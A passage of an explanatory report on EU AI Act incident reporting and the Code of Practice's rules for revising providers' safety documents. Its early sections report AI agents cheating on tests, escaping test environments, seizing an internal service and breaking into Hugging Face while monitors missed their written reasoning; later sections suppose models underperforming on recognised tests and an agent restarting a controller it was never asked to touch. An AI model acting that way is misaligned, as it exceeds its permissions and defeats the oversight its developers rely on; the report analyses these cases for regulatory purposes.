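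OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's own findings partly support METR's conclusion, since most agents already had the answer but believed it would not be enough to pass. The difference affects the correction, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to find out how the test is scored.

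The following table sorts the main causes by the Code's kinds of source, which OpenAI's post does not do.

| Cause | Kind of source | Correction OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Capability | Quarantine of the research model's parameters |
| Cheating, excessive persistence and adoption of other agents' goals | Propensity | Accelerated alignment training and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life |
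| Access to shared services and, through them, to the internet | Affordance | More isolated test environments and tighter network controls |
| Warning signs that staff did not connect | Human oversight | More monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a centralised incident response |

The first correction, in early July, dealt almost entirely with the third row. OpenAI closed the known routes, but the research model still tended to look for others and found one almost immediately. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, the digitalisation expert at the think tank cep, concludes that patching one flaw is no longer enough. He argues that the important question is whether a system can return to the same error by another route.

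Küsters is also sceptical about monitoring the models' reasoning. Some agents had openly written that their actions were probably unauthorised, but nobody picked out those passages among millions of others. OpenAI has since improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident. A monitor that finds known misconduct in hindsight may still miss a new kind, so the improvement is only modest evidence that this correction works.

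### Anthropic's three cases

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic found the cases in a review of more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by the OpenAI incident. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

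The immediate source of Anthropic's cases was thus a mistake in the environment, whereas OpenAI's agents had overcome controls. The review also shows why the Code requires Signatories to consider incidents at other companies. Anthropic might have found its cases much later without OpenAI's disclosure.

### The Code's clock in the Hugging Face case

The intrusion best fits the category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline. The two-day deadline probably did not apply, because Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure and OpenAI's account describes no irreversible disruption.

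If the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved, the initial report was due by 25 July. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification from OpenAI, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, so OpenAI would have met that deadline.

A less favourable reading starts from 5 July, when OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of one of its internal services. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The Code does not specify whether a breach of the provider's own systems is serious if no outsider is harmed, so OpenAI could reasonably have considered the event a near miss. In that case, the Code required OpenAI to take it into account but not to report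 it separately.

The later deadlines are harder to check. If OpenAI filed its initial report on 23 July and the incident remained unresolved, the first update was due by 20 August. If the incident counted as resolved on 26 August, when OpenAI published its plan, the final report was due by 25 October. But the Code requires a company to have adopted its corrective measures before an incident counts as resolved, and several of OpenAI's were still in progress. The Commission has declined to give details of its exchanges with OpenAI, so the public does not know what the notification contained, whether updates followed or when OpenAI considered the incident resolved.

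### Incidents during tests before release

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Küsters argues that it probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Hardwareluxx points out that this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It also reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

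The Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the intrusion, was already available in Europe, which weakens the case for an exemption. Sol played the smaller role, but it reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. That probably meets the Code's requirement, which is only that a model's involvement led to the breach directly or indirectly.

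An incident caused solely by an unreleased model would be harder to classify. If the model came from the same pre-training run as one on the market, the Commission would treat the two as one model and the duty to report could still apply. Otherwise, the most dangerous tests might fall outside the reporting rules, because companies run them before release. Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify this in guidance or through the Code.

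### Which reports the Commission has confirmed

The Commission has confirmed at least two notifications from OpenAI. One was about Hugging Face, and another, confirmed on 7 September, was an incident report about DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the site between 11 May and 2 July to 3,103 agents, which had used it as a message board. The Commission did not say when it received the DseWiki report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was on time.

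Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that it had not. An EFE report carried by Swissinfo and a Reuters report published by CNA as *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* both cite the Commission's spokesperson confirming that it had. The latter two reports are more persuasive because they draw on a public statement about this specific incident.

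A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that there was no formal report on a third case. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. If the researchers are right but the attempt caused no serious harm, the case may have been only a near miss. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

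Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them of the incidents before making them public. The officials did not call this a formal incident report, and no such report from Anthropic appears to have been confirmed.

### The Commission's response

The Commission's tone sharpened over the summer. In July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier praised the "good collaboration" with OpenAI. On 11 September, he said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news agency AFP. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

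The statement was a warning and did not require either company to act. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. These requests were separate from the first round in August, which went to more than 30 providers.

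In November, the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising the news outlet Rapporteur).

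If the incident reports had fully covered all nine items, the Commission would probably have needed to ask less about individual incidents. But its questions go beyond individual reports, since a count of all incidents would also show which ones a company had decided not to report. By mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty over these cases.

### An incident involving Lark-3

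On 10 November 2026, an electricity operator in Portugal tells Larkfield that intruders have reached its control software and cut off 30,000 homes for three hours. Some of the attack code resembles Lark-3's output. Power is back, so the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches may apply. But the operator does not yet know whether the attack has permanently damaged its equipment, so Larkfield works to the two-day deadline. It files its initial report on 12 November, stating that it does not yet know the root cause.

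The company's logs show that three vetted customers were front companies for the same criminal group, which had divided the attack among their accounts. Larkfield's monitor does not compare customers, so each account's share looked harmless. When testers imitate the method with three accounts, they obtain working attack code in 31 of 120 tasks, compared with 3 of 120 from a single account.

Larkfield closes the accounts, helps the operator repair its software and changes the monitor so that it links customers that share payment details or network addresses. Testers then try to avoid these links and succeed in 2 of 120 tasks. The company sends an update on 10 December and considers the incident resolved on 18 December, once the new monitor is running for all customers. Its final report is due by 16 February 2027.

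That report must also include two failed attempts from October, in which the same accounts asked for parts of a similar attack. An employee noticed one attempt but filed it as a billing problem because two customers were paying with the same card.

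## When must a provider revise its documents and safeguards as the technology changes?

After the attack on the Portuguese operator, Larkfield must do more than file incident reports. The reasons its Model Report gives for releasing Lark-3 no longer hold, so it must correct the report and check whether the underlying Framework is still adequate.

The Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, but sets no interval. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its example Framework, call for assessing a model throughout its life, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Code adds two fixed intervals and a list of events that require an earlier revision.

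### Every 12 months and every six months

Under Measure 1.3, a Signatory must assess its Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of the model. To assess adequacy, it considers whether its methods suit the risks of its models, given how it develops, sells and uses them now and expects to over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it lists every case in which it departed from the Framework, with the reasons, and makes a plan to address any risk of further departures.

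If the assessment shows that the Framework needs changing, the Signatory must update it without undue delay. It must give the AI Office the updated Framework, but the Code does not require it to send the assessment. A Signatory that breached its Framework but concludes that no update is needed could therefore withhold the assessment until the AI Office asks for it.

Measure 7.6 requires a Signatory to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. Each update must be based on a new full assessment, although the Signatory can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

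Samwald and colleagues allow three exceptions to the six-month rule:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed since the last report.
2. The Signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the Signatory has identified.

Read literally, the "and/or" in the first exception would excuse a company whose model had gained no new skills but had become much more deceptive. The Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves risk assessment, so the better reading is that all three must be unchanged. Even then, the exception does not account for changes in the model's surroundings, such as a tripling in the number of users.

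Under the second exception, a company does not have to write at length about a model it is about to replace. But the older model often stays on sale, and it may no longer count as one of the company's most capable once its successor is out. From then on, the company would have to write a new report on the older model only in response to an event, even if that model still had more users than its successor.

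### Events that require an earlier revision

None of the exceptions applies to updates triggered by events. A Signatory must update its Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. It must also assess its Framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. The Code gives examples of what can trigger each duty.

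| What has changed | Grounds for updating the Model Report | Grounds for assessing the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer | Material change in the risks, for example through new capabilities or propensities; a new way of developing models that could make risks unacceptable |
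| Its use | Material change in how people use it or build it into systems | No separate example |
| Safeguards | One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come true | Safeguards have become materially less effective |
| Incidents | A serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one | The same, if it probably means that a risk is unacceptable |
| Knowledge | Much better test methods, or signs that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate | No separate example |

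Most of these grounds also cover changes that the company can foresee. A company that knows in May that it will add a tool in June should start work on the revision in May.

The change in the last row can make a report outdated even if the model and its use stay the same. For example, researchers might discover that advanced models detect when they are being given a popular cyber test and deliberately underperform on it. Every company that relied on that test would then have weaker evidence than it thought.

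An incident at one company can also give another company with a similar model reason to revise its report. The Code defines a similar model by its capabilities, propensities and affordances, as far as the Signatory can judge them from the information it has. After the Hugging Face intrusion, any Signatory with comparably skilled agents had reason to check its own report.

The Code sets no fixed deadline for these updates, but a Signatory should complete them within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the grounds for them. For Lark-3, a reasonable time would be short, because other customers could copy the specific method used in the attack to get past the safeguards.

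### Lighter tests between full assessments

Measure 1.2 requires a company to keep assessing systemic risk between full assessments, so that it notices events it may need to act on. This includes quick, often automated tests at trigger points that the company sets in its Framework. The trigger points can be based on time, training computation, stage of development, number of users, computing power per answer or access to tools. These tests don't have to meet the Code's strict standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

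Under METR's template, the developer tests the model each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) doubles and after each phase of later training. The developer also tests the model before giving it to new teams, adding tools or using it to run important internal operations.

Testing each time the training compute doubles is convenient but spaces the tests unevenly. In a run of 4 × 10^25 operations, the size of Lark-3's, a company might test after 1, 2 and 4 × 10^25. Half the training would then happen between the last two tests, when the model is most capable. A company worried about sudden gains could add a test at 3 × 10^25.

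OpenAI's public framework is vaguer. It says the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The Code, by contrast, commits Signatories to running them. Waiting for a reason to believe that the risk profile has changed is also partly circular, since one purpose of a lighter test is to find changes that nobody yet suspects.

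### Monitoring after release

The other main source of information is monitoring, which lasts from the day a model goes on the market until the provider retires it. Under Measure 3.5, the Signatory must collect what it needs to judge whether a risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code's examples of methods include:

- feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws;
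- searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model;
- logging and analysis of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- records of customers who broke the rules of use, and of what happened afterwards;
- checks on things that only the provider can see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

A Signatory that sells its own applications must monitor the model inside them. It can see much less when other companies build on its model, and even less when anyone can download the parameters. It then has to rely on public traces such as malware and forum posts, which usually appear after the misuse.

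The Signatory must also give a suitable number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the reasoning of both. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, nor may it retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules of conduct. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

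At the Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use after release can support monitoring and help assess systemic risk, according to CADE's summary. A second CADE summary adds that usage data can help providers identify and manage risks that appear after release. Both summaries describe this data as a complement to tests before release.

The Taskforce's discussion is better understood as advice on how to meet an existing commitment, because Measure 3.5 has required monitoring since the Code's publication in 2025. Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, dates the AI Office's own report on the meeting to 3 August and presents the statement as a new burden, under which companies that test once and then stop no longer meet the Commission's expectations. Such companies already fell short under Measure 3.5. The discussion suggests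 that the AI Office will expect a six-month update to draw on real use as well as on repeated laboratory tests.

### Changes that a provider makes on purpose

A stricter rule applies when the provider itself changes the model. If a deliberate change requires an updated Model Report, the provider must complete the full assessment and the updated report before offering the change on the market.

The provider chooses when to make such a change, so it can plan the assessment in advance, but it can respond to an incident or a new kind of attack only after it has happened. Testing before the change also costs less than correcting problems afterward.

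The rule does not cover every software update. Fixing spelling errors in Lark-3's answers, for example, does not undermine the company's reasons for accepting the cyber risk. The rule also does not apply to a change the company keeps for internal use, but the company must still update the report within a reasonable time and may not use a model whose risks are unacceptable.

The Code requires a Signatory to complete the updated report before launching the change, but not to deliver it by then. The Signatory has five business days after the update is "confirmed" to give the AI Office access, and the same period applies to an updated Framework. An update is confirmed when the people responsible under the Signatory's own rules have approved the text. The Signatory therefore decides when the five days begin, although approval cannot sensibly come after the launch.

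The 15-business-day extension for a first Model Report is also available for updates, on the same conditions. The text does not make clear whether the 15 days replace the five or are added to them. The extension is meant to make it easier to place a model on the market, which fits a planned launch better than an update after an incident, when the AI Office needs the information most.

### What a changelog has to show

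Every updated Framework or Model Report must contain a changelog with a version number, the date of the change and a description of how and why the company changed the document. An entry such as "revised to reflect product improvements" would give little reason for the change. A useful entry for a Framework might state that the company raised its limit for successful attacks from 10% to 12% of tasks and give the evidence for doing so.

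OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update to its public framework. This helps outside readers, but the deadline for giving the AI Office the underlying Framework is still five business days.

### One year in the life of Lark-4

Larkfield places its next model, Lark-4, on the market on 1 March 2027 and delivers the Model Report the same day. Lark-4 comes from a new pre-training run, so it is a separate model from Lark-3. If nothing changed, the first exception would apply, so no update would be due in September.

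In spring, however, Larkfield decides to let Lark-4 run code on customers' live networks to test repairs there. This is a new affordance, and the company listed such a tool in Lark-3's records as a reason to reopen the entry on cyber risk. It schedules five weeks of testing, because the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

| Date | What happens | Rule behind it |
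|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Lark-4 goes on the market with its Model Report | Report due by release |
| 3 May to 4 June | Larkfield assesses the model with the new tool | Full assessment before a deliberate change |
| 11 June | The risk committee approves version 1.1 of the report | Update complete before the change |
| 14 June | Vetted customers receive the tool | Launch permitted |
| 16 June | The AI Office receives version 1.1 | Five business days, ending on 18 June |
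| 1 September | No report due | Six months from release, but the June update restarted the interval |
| 28 September | Larkfield assesses its Framework | 12 months from the release of Lark-3 |
| 16 December | Next Model Report due | Six months from the June update |
| 1 March 2028 | Latest date for a Framework assessment, counted from Lark-4 | 12 months from its release |

The May tests reveal a scenario that the original report did not contain. While checking a repair, Lark-4 sometimes restarts a live controller that the customer never asked it to touch. Larkfield now requires an engineer to approve every command that alters a live system. The changelog for version 1.1 records the new tool, the new scenario, the approval step and the reason for it.

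The new date is in December because the natural reading of "at least every six months" is that any complete update starts a new interval. A minor correction to the text would not start one, because the updated report must be based on a full assessment.

The dates for the Framework are less certain. Under the Code, the 12 months run from the release of "the model", which is unclear for a company with two models and one Framework. Counting from Lark-4's release gives 1 March 2028, but counting from Lark-3's gives 28 September 2027. Larkfield meets both dates by holding the assessment in September 2027.

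### Are the intervals short enough?

AI progresses quickly compared with these intervals. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks which language model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that rate, the lead changes three or four times in six months. However, Epoch counts any increase as a change, including some within the margin of error, so there were fewer clear advances.

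Another common measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, put it at roughly four months. If length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months:

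| Interval | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (Model Report) | 2.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 months (Framework assessment) | 8 times | 7.2 times |

The trend compares each new generation of models with earlier ones, so a six-month-old Model Report does not necessarily underestimate its model by a factor of 2.8. An unchanged model does not improve by itself, though users may learn to get more out of it, and each new model needs its own report before release. The greater danger is that a report falls behind a long series of upgrades from one pre-training run, because the Commission treats them all as a single model. The rule on deliberate changes should catch the large upgrades, so the six-month date matters mainly for what that rule misses.

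The trend affects the Framework more, because the Framework has to work for models that do not exist yet. If cyber skills followed the same trend, a company whose best model now manages one-hour challenges would reach the eight-hour cyber tier in METR's template in about 12 months, when its next Framework assessment was due. It would have to prepare the stricter safeguards well before then, so the Code's requirement to forecast when the company will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far is at least as important as the annual assessment.

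Other companies' models can also change the risk. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Attackers may therefore gain free access, within a single reporting interval, to capabilities that only a few companies offered when the provider wrote its report. This could increase the total risk while reducing the share for which any one provider is responsible.

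None of these figures measures risk, which also depends on a model's propensities, its safeguards, the people who use it and the systems they might attack. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The disclosures may have made systems safer by allowing developers to repair the flaws. They also gave attackers a list of flaws to exploit in systems that had not yet installed the repairs. Either way, a provider's assumptions about the balance between attackers and defenders could have become outdated within weeks, even if its own model had not changed.

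### Fixed dates or the provider's judgement

Fixed dates are predictable for companies and easy to enforce. If a report is due on 1 September and does not arrive, the AI Office can ask why without first proving that anything has changed. A fixed date also requires a company to look for gradual changes that never raised an alarm.

But more frequent full assessments would take a lot of time. A company that had to complete one every seven weeks, to match the median in Epoch's count, would need about seven a year. If each took 20 business days of testing, the company would spend about 30 weeks a year on tests, often on a model that had barely changed. Its safety staff would have less time to investigate the events that matter. Six months is a defensible compromise as long as the lighter tests and the event triggers work.

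Those triggers depend on the provider's judgement, and most of them contain the word "material". A company that followed OpenAI's public summary of its framework literally, for example, could skip reports that the Code requires. OpenAI says that every six months it will "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models, while the Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies. OpenAI considers no update necessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed, but the Code's exception does not contain that word and also covers propensities and affordances. The summary's examples of triggers include serious incidents but not near misses. OpenAI's full Framework may be stricter, and the company's commitments as a Signatory apply regardless.

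Some discretion is unavoidable, because no list could specify in advance which small updates will matter. A company can limit that discretion by defining material change in numbers and choosing the right version to compare against. In June 2027, testers get past Lark-4's safeguards in 3 of 120 tasks, and the uncertainty range for their success rate extends to about 7%. They succeed in 5 tasks after a small update in August, and in 7 after another in October. Each increase could be chance, so a team that compared each version only with the one before might see nothing material. But the October count is more than double June's, and the top of the range is now about 12%, above Larkfield's limit of 10%. Waiting for the December report would delay this finding by two months. Larkfield therefore compares each version with the last one that went through a full assessment, and stops the October update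 before customers receive it.

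## How do the rules themselves change, and what must providers do then?

Larkfield stopped its October update because the model had changed but the company's limit had not. The law, or the accepted reading of it, can also change while a model and its use stay the same.

As a rule, only the EU's legislators can amend the Act, but the European Commission can adapt a few parts on its own. Much of what a provider does also depends on texts with less legal force, which can change without a vote in Parliament. The table below ranks the routes by legal force.

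| Route | Who decides | How fast | Does it bind non-signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months in 2025–26; over three years for the original Act | Yes |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Several months | Yes |
| Implementing act | Commission, with a committee of member states | Several months | Yes, though the effect of approving a code is unclear |
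| Harmonised standard | European standardisation organisations, at the Commission's request | Usually years | No, but following it creates a presumption of conformity |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | Months | No, but the Commission follows them in enforcement |
| Revision of the Code | AI Office organises it; each Signatory decides whether to sign | About ten months for the first version | No, but they may have to compare their measures with it |
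| Shared interpretation | AI Office, after discussion with Signatories | Weeks | No |

### What the Commission can change by itself

A delegated act lets the Commission change or supplement details of a law that Parliament and the Council have adopted. Chapter V provides for four kinds:

- Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the computation threshold and add benchmarks or indicators for high-impact capabilities.
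- Under Article 52(4), it can change the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model.
- Under Article 53(5), it can prescribe how providers measure and calculate certain items in their technical documentation, such as training computation and energy use.
- Under Article 53(6), it can change Annexes XI and XII, which list what providers must document for the authorities and for companies that build on their models.

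Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts a delegated act. The act enters into force only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

The threshold is the best-known rule that may change. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 operations as an initial figure, which then corresponded to training costs of tens of millions of euros. It adds that the group of models with systemic risk may change over time because the state of the art advances and society may adapt to more advanced models. For example, if most electricity operators had repaired the flaws that a model like Lark-3 can find, the model might no longer pose a systemic risk to them.

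A higher threshold would not necessarily release Larkfield from its duties. If the threshold rose to 10^26 operations, Lark-3 would no longer fall under the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities. A lower threshold would extend the duties to companies that have never written a Framework.

Article 53(6) could matter more for documenting sources. If the Commission used it to add a written record of each source to the documentation required by Annex XI, every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to keep one, including providers that have not signed the Code.

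Under Article 56(6), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission may approve a code of practice and give it "a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, which lays down uniform conditions for applying a law. The Act does not explain this phrase. It could mean that the Code becomes compulsory for Meta and other non-signatories, or only that authorities throughout the EU must recognise the Code as a way to comply. The second reading is more plausible, because Article 55(2) lets providers demonstrate compliance by other means. In September 2026, the Commission still described the Code as a voluntary tool.

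### What the July 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the only amendment of the Act so far to affect these rules, and it passed quickly. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

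That was six days before many duties for high-risk systems would have started to apply, so the legislators had a strong reason to hurry. They might take longer over a dispute about the safety of frontier models, where no deadline would force them to agree.

The regulation mainly concerns AI systems. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, is therefore too broad in concluding that they rolled back nothing already in force. But its conclusion is right about the duties in Chapter V, which still apply from 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's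 *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Some of the changes nevertheless affect model providers, including one on sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended this permission to other providers, including model providers, if the processing is strictly necessary and they meet the same conditions. The Code lists discriminatory bias among the propensities that can be sources of systemic risk, and it is hard to test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. The amendment makes it easier to examine this bias but does not require anyone to do so.

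The changes also give the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or another company in the same group, developed both. Some exceptions apply, particularly where a specialised national authority already supervises the sector. If Larkfield turned Lark-3 into its own tool for reviewing software, the AI Office would normally supervise the tool as well as the model. An electricity operator that built a similar tool would remain under national supervision.

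The amending regulation also calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff and technical expertise for its tasks. This is in a recital, so it does not guarantee any particular budget.

### Standards for Article 55 are still missing

A European standardisation organisation adopts a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. The presumption of conformity applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

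So far, there appears to be no such standard for Article 55. The law firm Akin reports on Mondaq (2026) that the first European standard supporting the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. The standardisation organisations expected the other standards for high-risk systems to follow in late 2026 or early 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code is expected to fill the gap for general-purpose models until August 2027 or later.

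If the standardisation organisations refuse a request or miss its deadline, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications instead. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their definition as technical specifications that offer a means of complying with certain requirements. The Commission adopts them through an implementing act, so it could complete them without the consent of the industry experts who write most standards.

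A standard would also end the period in which Signatories can rely on the Code. A company whose records follow the Code's measures would then have to check which of those measures the standard covers. Discarding the rest would be unwise, because the presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers.

### Have the Commission's guidelines changed?

The Commission can revise its guidelines on general-purpose models without Parliament or the Council. Such a revision could have large effects, for example if the Commission stopped treating all versions from one pre-training run as a single model.

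There is no good evidence that the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government website, dates them to 18 July 2025 and includes no later version. Another legal update on Mondaq (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026. The day and month are the same, so the 2026 date is probably an error. A compliance team that relied on the update could waste time looking for changes that do not exist.

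### Terms that raise the standard without a new text

Some duties become stricter without being amended. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models with tools that reflect the state of the art, and the Code uses that term and "appropriate" throughout.

Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept at a given time as the best for assessing and mitigating those risks. The state of the art goes further, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. According to the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

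The same sentence can therefore require more in 2028 than in 2025. When Larkfield released Lark-3, its monitor examined each customer separately, which may have been defensible at the time. After the attack in Portugal, Larkfield linked related accounts. If other providers did the same and published good results, a company that still examined customers separately would find it hard to call its safeguards appropriate.

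Under flexible terms, researchers can develop a better test in the spring and providers can adopt it by the summer, while a formal revision of the Code might take until the following year. Flexible terms also make it harder to satisfy the text without reducing the risk. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) left out key performance indicators and said they should not be expected in the final version. Fixed indicators would have been easier to check, but companies could have aimed for the numbers and neglected dangers they did not measure.

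The drawback is legal uncertainty, because a company cannot tell from the text alone which test it must run. It has to follow research and guess which results the AI Office will consider established. After an incident, a method that only two laboratories had used may look like the obvious choice. This uncertainty hurts small providers more because they have fewer people to read the literature. They may also be unable to adopt a rival's best methods if the rival keeps them secret.

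If best practice depends on what providers accept, an industry that tests lightly could keep the standard low. The definition of the state of the art limits this danger, because independent researchers can advance the forefront even if most companies ignore them.

A provider can best protect itself by dating its reasons for choosing its methods, which Signatories must record anyway. A record from September 2026, for example, can show what the company knew when it chose a method, though not that the choice was right. The Cambridge Commentary, which the Institute for Law & AI helped to launch, can also help because it sets out the strongest arguments on each side of a disputed provision, though courts do not have to follow them.

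### When will the Code be revised?

Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice as appropriate, particularly in light of new standards, but sets no interval. The European Commission has said that the AI Office will review the Code "at least every two years", which means by 10 July 2027 if the period began with publication.

A review need not lead to a revision, but new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the Act could justify one. The European Commission says the drafters made the Code as future-proof as possible, but that it will still need periodic updates.

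At the four-month doubling rate that Anthropic reported, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 64-fold in the two years between reviews. The AI Office can start a review earlier and may propose a faster procedure for reviews and updates. It would probably need one for an urgent change, because the original drafting was slow. Participants sent 427 submissions to the first consultation, which closed in September 2024, and several hundred more on the first two drafts. The Code appeared in July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act.

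The third draft of the Code anticipated the need for faster updates. Oliver and colleagues wanted the Code to make them easier, and suggested referring to sources that change continuously, such as incident databases, risk registers and AI Office guidance. A reference to an incident database stays current without a new vote, but the provider then has to check the database for new entries. They also expected that some models, such as those used in AI agents, might need additional measures. An appendix to the draft's safety and security section contained recommendations to the AI Office on review and adaptation.

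In September 2026, the European Commission mentioned no revision in its description of the Code. After the Hugging Face intrusion, agents would be an obvious subject for a revision, especially tests that cause harm before a model's release. In an undated FAQ, the Commission called its thinking on agents preliminary and said that several parts of the Code already cover them, so it may prefer to publish guidance before revising the Code.

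A revised Code would not automatically commit those who signed the old one. The AI Office will send them the new text and invite them to sign it, and they may refuse. The Commission has not explained what effect their signature on the old version would then have. A company that refused would probably have to explain why its measures were still adequate, much as a non-signatory does now.

### The Signatory Taskforce

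Between formal revisions, Signatories and the AI Office discuss the Code's meaning in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members and reports a first meeting on 30 January 2026. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, most Signatories have joined. The AI Office must convene at least one meeting a year, and it had held four by 17 July.

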